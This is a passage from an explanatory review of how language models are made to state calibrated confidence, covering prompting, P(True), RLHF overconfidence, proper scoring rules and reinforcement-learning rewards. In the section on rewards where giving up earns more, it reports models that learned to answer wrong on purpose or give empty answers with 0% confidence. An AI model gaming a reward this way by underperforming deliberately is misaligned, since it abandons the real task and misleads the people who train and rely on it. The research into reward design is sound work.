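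Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they showed models the exact test questions and asked for their expected success rates. The models' forecasts of their own success correlated at 0.43 with their actual results. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.40.

A model may have more information about what it will say than about whether its answer is right. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models without fine-tuning estimated the distribution of their own outputs better than other models did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models used privileged access when explaining their own internal mechanisms. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behavior, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

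*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that a model can sometimes predict its own output by working out internally what it would say. This doesn't reveal whether the output is correct, because correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

Maths was an apparent exception in the study by Moran and Whiting, because differences in confidence predicted success even between equally accurate models. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before replying.

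## Was fine-tuning needed, or would a prompt have done?

Moran and Whiting asked models about their confidence without first training them for it. Early users of GPT-3 had tried something similar two years before Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model.

When GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, outside users could not fine-tune it and could only change the prompt, the text that the model continues. In *GPT 3*, the writer Gwern Branwen reports that this was often enough, because GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a description or a few examples, with no change to its parameters.

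One of Branwen's prompts had GPT-3 attach confidence levels to trivia answers. GPT-3 had to choose a label, such as "highly likely" or "remote", before writing each answer, much as P(IK) is estimated before any answer. When someone tried the format on arithmetic and asked for half of 102, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, 50.5, and labelled it "remote".

Lin and colleagues credit Branwen with showing that GPT-3 could express uncertainty in words on simple trivia when given examples of the same kind. They claim to be the first to show that a model's stated confidence in its own answers was calibrated.

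*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a related prompt by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. The prompt introduced a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense questions. It worked, which Cammarata attributed to GPT-3 trying to continue the text as the AI in the prompt would, whether or not that produces the right answer. On this view, GPT-3's expressed doubt depends partly on the character in the prompt.

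Branwen also argued that when a prompt fails, the problem may be the prompt, since a different one might succeed. A bad result from one prompt therefore can't show that a model needs fine-tuning.

### Fifty worked examples

Lin and colleagues tested how far examples in a prompt could replace fine-tuning. They gave the original GPT-3 between 1 and 50 examples from the Add-subtract group, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a percentage. In one example, the question was to round 57,368 to the nearest 100, the answer was 57,400 and the confidence was 19%. The prompt ended with a test question, such as 5 × 145, and GPT-3's answer, leaving the confidence blank.

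They drew new examples at random for every test question. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent example.

With few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated on both Multi-answer and Multiply-divide. It began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 its calibration curves were close to those of the fine-tuned model, which had trained on about 2,700. Lin and colleagues published only curves, not scores, for this test. The fine-tuned model was also a weak standard on Multiply-divide, because its percentages were less well calibrated than a single fixed percentage used for every question.

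The comparison favored the prompt in another way. For the fine-tuned model, Lin and colleagues used the percentage that it wrote. For the prompted model, they took the five most probable tokens and averaged their values:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the percentage that a token stands for and $w_i$ is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose GPT-3 gives "0%" a probability of 0.4, and "59%" and "67%" a probability of 0.3 each. The average is $0.3 \times 59 + 0.3 \times 67 = 37.8\%$, but the model would write "0%".

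For the fine-tuned model, averaging improved the MSE by only half a point on each test group. Lin and colleagues say averaging makes more difference when a model has seen few examples, but they don't report what the prompted GPT-3 would have written without it. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3's token probabilities contained a roughly calibrated estimate after 50 examples, but not that its written answers would have stated one.

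Prompting avoided fine-tuning but still required most of the work of making the labels. Each percentage came from marking 100 of GPT-3's answers to one sub-task. Fifty random examples would come from about 40 of the 109 sub-tasks on average, so a single prompt relied on about 4,000 marked answers.

Lin and colleagues see the result as evidence that GPT-3 already represented something related to its chance of being right. They think fifty examples, a tiny fraction of the possible questions, are too few for GPT-3 to learn new features that would work on both test groups. GPT-3 may have used the examples only to identify which task to do.

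The prompting result is a good argument that GPT-3 was using features it already had, especially since nothing it picks up from one prompt carries over to the next. But, as with the embeddings, those features could simply have represented how difficult the questions were.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues used prompts to obtain a measure of confidence called P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt repeats the question, gives that answer as the "Proposed Answer" and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Lin and colleagues' indirect logit is nearly the same measure, but they fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce it.

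The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged right and wrong options from existing multiple-choice tests, although it was overconfident at the extremes. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily than their own. They suggest that a model's own answers often lie near the boundary of what it would rate as correct, or that the model is overconfident about them.

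In the P(True) experiments, putting twenty worked examples in the prompt largely fixed the model's calibration. The examples improved AUROC much less, so the model could already rank its answers almost as well without them. They mainly taught it which probabilities to use. But they came from the same test as the questions, so the results don't show whether such examples would help on unfamiliar tasks. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, gave GPT-3 examples of addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of arithmetic.

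Performance improved further when the model saw five of its own answers before judging one of them. In the published example, the question is who the third US president was. The five answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list is useful evidence because Jefferson appears twice and Monroe only once.

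This helped on all the short-answer tasks but less on programming and school maths, where the model judged whole programs or written solutions. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so it is harder to see which ones agree.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. So a model could pick out its more reliable answers without fine-tuning, given a good prompt and access to its token probabilities.

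When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and adding 20 examples to the prompt did not help.

### What human feedback changed

The models in these experiments had learned only to predict text. Soon afterwards, most people were using chat models such as ChatGPT, which developers train further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training rewards the kind of reply that human raters prefer.

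Chat models trained with RLHF follow instructions, so a user can ask one for a probability without giving any examples. But RLHF can damage the token probabilities that P(True) depends on. Pretraining teaches a model to match how often each continuation occurs in text, and RLHF then rewards it for putting most of its probability on the preferred reply.

Kadavath and colleagues saw this damage in a brief experiment with an RLHF version of their own model. Its probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions, but dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed all three. In terms of probabilities, the correction is

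$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}, \qquad T = 2.5$$

With two options, the temperature adjustment turns 99% confidence into 86% and 90% into 71%. Since the same temperature worked on all three sets, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

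### Just asking a chat model

Chat models were fairly good at giving a probability when asked. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five of them on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the basic prompt, they asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. In another, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and counted the guess with the highest probability as the answer.

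Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that matched the most common answer. Each cell below gives three calibration errors (ECE), first for this share, then for the written probability when the model gave one guess, and last for the written probability when it gave four.

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
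|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

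The written probability was better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers in 12 of the 15 cases when the model gave one guess, and in 14 when it gave four. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Showing a model five of its own answers had similarly helped P(True).

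Tian and colleagues tested P(True) on ChatGPT by asking it, without examples, whether its answers were true and estimating the probability from repeated replies. The calibration error on trivia was 0.164, worse than using either the agreement among sampled answers or the probability ChatGPT wrote out.

Written probabilities had less of an advantage over agreement once Tian and colleagues corrected both measures with a temperature fitted to marked answers. On trivia, agreement then had the better Brier score for four of the five models. For Claude 1, agreement scored 0.117 and the written probability with one guess scored 0.160. Much of the benefit of asking for a number therefore came from a more sensible level of confidence, which a simple correction could also provide.

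On the misconception questions, however, where models may repeat the same popular error, the written probability still had the better Brier score for all five models. The confidence ChatGPT and GPT-4 expressed did seem to reflect the risk in these questions. When Tian and colleagues had them state their confidence with a phrase from a list instead of a number, both used much less confident phrases on this set than on trivia or science.

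The results also depended on the details of the prompt. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its probability in a second reply, the calibration error rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science. Having the model explain its reasoning step by step did not help.

### Prompted confidence in 2026

Small open models are still badly overconfident when prompted. Wang and colleagues measured the written confidence of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual. Its accuracy was 59% on the maths problems and 45% on the others. If it was overconfident throughout, its calibration errors of 0.344 and 0.469 imply an average confidence of about 94% on maths and 92% on the rest, so its confidence hardly changed although its accuracy differed by 14 points. Steyvers and colleagues found similar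 overconfidence in GPT-4.1-mini before they trained it.

The next table compares the prompted model with versions that Wang and colleagues trained on maths problems. The reinforcement learning uses an existing method that rewards correct answers and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence.

| Qwen3-8B | Maths (AUROC / Brier / ECE) | Other questions (AUROC / Brier / ECE) |
|---|---|---|
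| Prompt only | 0.719 / 0.332 / 0.344 | 0.657 / 0.452 / 0.469 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.799 / 0.173 / 0.142 | 0.612 / 0.292 / 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.824 / 0.144 / 0.145 | 0.694 / 0.311 / 0.312 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 / 0.128 / 0.086 | 0.713 / 0.232 / 0.182 |

Stating 59% confidence for every maths problem would have given a Brier score of 0.241, and stating 45% for every non-maths question would have given 0.248. The prompted model did worse than these constants on both sets. The fine-tuned model also did worse on the unfamiliar questions, where only the combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning narrowly beat the best constant.

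Larger models can do better, but how well they do depends heavily on the questions. Nearly all the models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested were well calibrated on calculations, which they seldom got wrong. In Liu and Cohan's study, however, the confidence behind even GPT-5's hedging phrases changed from one set of questions to another.

### What fine-tuning adds to a good prompt

In 2022, fine-tuning enabled GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage without 50 examples in every prompt or an average over token probabilities. Judging by the curves, it seems to have improved calibration little beyond what those examples achieved. Kadavath and colleagues had to fine-tune for P(IK) because the new output they attached to the model could not predict anything until it was trained, but they obtained P(True) by prompting alone.

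Chat models now state a probability when asked, so that step no longer needs fine-tuning. The probability is often too high, but developers can correct it afterwards if they have some answers marked right or wrong. Tian and colleagues reduced ChatGPT's calibration error on science questions from 0.234 to 0.084 by rescaling its stated probabilities with a fitted temperature. Like fine-tuning, this correction can fail when the questions change.

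A correction of this kind moves the numbers up or down but keeps their order, so it cannot improve AUROC. A higher AUROC is therefore the clearest sign that training has done more than adjust the scale. Supervised fine-tuning on maths raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.08 on maths but lowered it by about 0.05 on other questions. With reinforcement learning added, its AUROC exceeded the prompted model's by 0.14 on maths and 0.06 on other questions.

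Part of that lead may come from the prompt Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Asking for four guesses instead of one cut ChatGPT's calibration error on science questions by almost three quarters, and Qwen3-8B might also do better with a different prompt. But asking for four guesses did little to improve how well ChatGPT's confidence ranked its answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by how accurate the answers remain as a system discards the least confident ones, and the score on science questions rose only from 0.744 to 0.763.

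## Is the average accuracy of a group of questions the right training target?

Lin and colleagues labelled every question in a sub-task with GPT-3's average accuracy on that sub-task, so the labels could not teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within it. They acknowledged that the answer "100" to 10 × 10 might get a low-confidence label, even though the question is easy, because most products of two-digit numbers are hard for GPT-3. *ConfTuner* also objects that group labels treat all the questions in a group as equivalent.

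### One right answer, one wrong answer, one label

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using a sub-task of two questions. GPT-3 gets one right and one wrong, so the training label for both is 50%. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in the right answer and 0% in the wrong one. Its Brier score is 0, the best possible, but both confidences are 50 percentage points from the label. Training would push them towards 50%, which would worsen the Brier score to 0.25.

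Some algebra shows what the label leaves out. In a sub-task with accuracy $\hat p$, let $q_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{mean}\,(q_i-y_i)^2 = \text{mean}\,(q_i-\hat p)^2 + \hat p(1-\hat p) - 2\,\text{Cov}(q,y)$$

The first term on the right is the squared distance from the label, and the second is fixed. The covariance is positive when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For the two questions above, the sum is $0.25 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0$. Training on the label reduces the first term, but if the model always states $\hat p$, both the first term and the covariance are zero.

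Lin and colleagues saw this conflict during training. GPT-3 kept fitting the labels more closely, but its Brier score on individual training questions stopped improving or got worse. They therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of the 10,900 examples. They chose this point using only the training questions, and longer training did not improve calibration on either test group.

The equation also implies that if GPT-3's percentages moved closer to the labels while its Brier score got worse, the covariance must have fallen. GPT-3 would then have been separating right from wrong answers within sub-tasks to some extent before further training suppressed this ability. The evidence is only suggestive, because Lin and colleagues measured the fit to the labels by token probabilities rather than distance in percentage points, and did not publish figures for the change in the Brier score.

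### When the average is the best forecast

There is a good case for using a group's average accuracy as the training target. If a forecaster knows only that a question comes from a sub-task on which GPT-3 is right 61% of the time, a forecast of 61% has the lowest expected Brier score. A different number is better only if the question or answer differs from the rest of the sub-task in a way the model can detect. Lin and colleagues divided the tasks by number of digits and number format, which leaves fewer such differences within each sub-task.

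Averaging also reduces noise. The mark for a single answer is either 0% or 100%, so at an accuracy of 61% it has a standard deviation of 49 points. The average of 100 marks has a standard deviation of about five points. Because each label summarized a whole sub-task, the labels on GPT-3's 2,700 training examples drew on all 10,900 marks. If each example had been labeled with only its own mark, there would have been about 25 marks per sub-task, enough to estimate the accuracy to within about ten points.

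Using a group's average accuracy as the training target suits arithmetic, where a program can produce a hundred similar questions. Trivia questions do not come in such groups, and Kadavath and colleagues gave each question its own target when they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer.

### A penalty that is lowest for the true probability

Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, and it needs no probability labels. The Brier score is one such rule. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected penalty, $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, is lowest at $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.7, the average penalty for stating 70% is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. It rises to 0.25 for stating 50% or 90%, and to 0.30 for stating 100%.

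Training can use this penalty without knowing that $p$ is 0.7. The model writes an answer and a confidence level, a program grades the answer, and the reward is the negative of the Brier penalty. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Over many answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 70% gets the highest average reward. As with the indirect logit, the model can state a confidence different from a sub-task's average when it detects a clue, such as 10 × 10 being easier than other products.

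### Training on individual marks

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Doubt* that confidence trained on constructed labels can only be as good as those labels. Like Lin and colleagues, they kept the answers fixed and trained only the confidence, which their model wrote as a whole number from 0 to 10. Their penalty was log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule and was used to score BlenderBot's calibrator. They kept the probability slightly away from 0 and 1, where the penalty could be infinite.

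They trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. The model's calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The higher AUROC means the model got better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A probe trained on the model's internal states had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.817).

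The skill carried over only partly to other questions. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration error did not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after).

Supervised training can also use individual marks if its loss function changes. With the usual loss, the model would write only "100%" or "0%". *ConfTuner* instead averages the Brier penalty over every number the model might write:

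$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the model's probability of writing $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answers that are right 61% of the time, putting a weight of 0.61 on "100" and 0.39 on "0" gives an expected loss of 0.48, while putting all the weight on "61" gives 0.24. The expected loss is a weighted average of the numbers' individual losses, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number with the lowest loss, which is the one closest to the true probability. Supervised learning on right-or-wrong marks can therefore produce a written "61%", provided the loss treats the numbers as probabilities.

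The researchers needed only 2,000 training questions with one answer each. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors, whereas each run by Bani-Harouni and colleagues took seven days on one processor of the same type. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Model | Calibration error before and after | AUROC before and after |
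|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277, 0.108 | 0.59, 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439, 0.188 | 0.52, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378, 0.287 | 0.62, 0.69 |

Accuracy often fell a little, as when Llama's dropped from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5 remained badly miscalibrated even on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.42 at an accuracy of 29%. A proper scoring rule determines which stated confidence would be best, but it does not guarantee that training will reach it.

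Neither study trained a model on group averages for comparison, so their results show that training on individual marks works, but not how much better it is than training on Lin and colleagues' labels. One test in *ConfTuner* suggests that the particular answer matters. When the researchers asked the trained Llama model for its confidence before its answer instead of after, its average calibration error rose from 0.108 to 0.177 and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64. But the model had trained with the answer first, so the unfamiliar order may explain part of the difference.

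### Why rewarding only correctness encourages guessing

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the answers themselves, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a guess given with 100% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 10%.

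*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. Guo, Gu and colleagues later used the same reward. For any answer, the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance $p$ of being right, and it is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its probability accurately.

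They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The table also includes a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

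| Training | HotpotQA (accuracy / AUROC / ECE) | Six other sets (accuracy / AUROC / ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

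The model trained only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every HotpotQA question. Its calibration error there was still lower than the untrained model's because its accuracy had risen. On the other six sets, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration error was higher.

Adding the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of this improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The error was 0.09 with the penalty but no analysis, and 0.34 when the correctness-only model was asked to analyze its uncertainty.

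On unfamiliar questions, the error of 0.21 was the lowest of the four but still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems to train the model. The Brier penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier was equally well calibrated and better at ranking the answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

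Training with the combined reward also gave an AUROC of 0.78 when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 example analyses. However, the model's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8% with this step and 50.9% without it. The model often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

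### When giving up earns more

The Brier penalty is unsafe on its own if training can also change the answers. A model can then make a low forecast accurate by answering badly, as Li and colleagues saw. Damani and colleagues tried this penalty alone on the model they had already trained for correctness. The model's accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

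A reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough relative to the penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out where the balance lies. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that states its true chance earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This expected reward is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero. Below 50%, the model therefore does better by answering wrong on purpose than by trying. With log loss in place of the doubled Brier penalty, that threshold rises to about 65%.

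They tested these rewards on three small open models. The next table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA questions from which they had randomly removed two paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
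| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if it stopped answering questions it was unlikely to get right. Models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The calculation shows when giving up would earn a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to give up during training. With the doubled penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of maths problems and fell to almost zero on another. Damani and colleagues also tried log loss with their larger model on HotpotQA and still got 59.5% accuracy.

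Even a reward that never favours giving up can lead to lower accuracy. One that Tan and colleagues designed this way resulted in 33% accuracy on easy problems in the second maths set, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward.

### Confidence levels a model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning has another weakness, because a model learns only from the confidence levels it actually tries. Wang and colleagues found that recent open models rarely state a confidence below 50%, and they worked out why training is slow to change this. Suppose a model writes confidence level $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that level earns an average reward of $u_i$. If the average over all levels is $J$, the training signal for the level's raw score $\eta_i$ is

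$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model writes "30%" in one reply out of a thousand, the factor $\pi_i$ is 0.001, so training hardly reinforces that number even when it would be the best one to state. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward used by Damani and colleagues. On the harder of two sets of maths problems, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

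Their remedy was to use supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model would already write a wide range of numbers when reinforcement learning began. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer the target

$$\text{target} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{success rate on the question}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong})$$

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. The average target still matches the success rate, since $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 30 = 60\%$. For Lin and colleagues' two-question sub-task, the same formula would give labels of 75% and 25% instead of 50% for both.

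Of the targets calculated this way, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model got many of the questions right every time or wrong every time. Wang and colleagues therefore chose an equal number of training examples for each target value. They trained the model to state low confidence on its wrong answers, but used only right answers to train its reasoning, so that it would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

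Adding this step before reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-8B's calibration on both maths and other questions, as the comparison with prompting showed. It also reduced average calibration error with four other reinforcement learning methods, including that of Bani-Harouni and colleagues. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, the model's average confidence followed the difficulty of the questions more closely, with the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rising from 0.77 to 0.96 across eight sets of maths problems.
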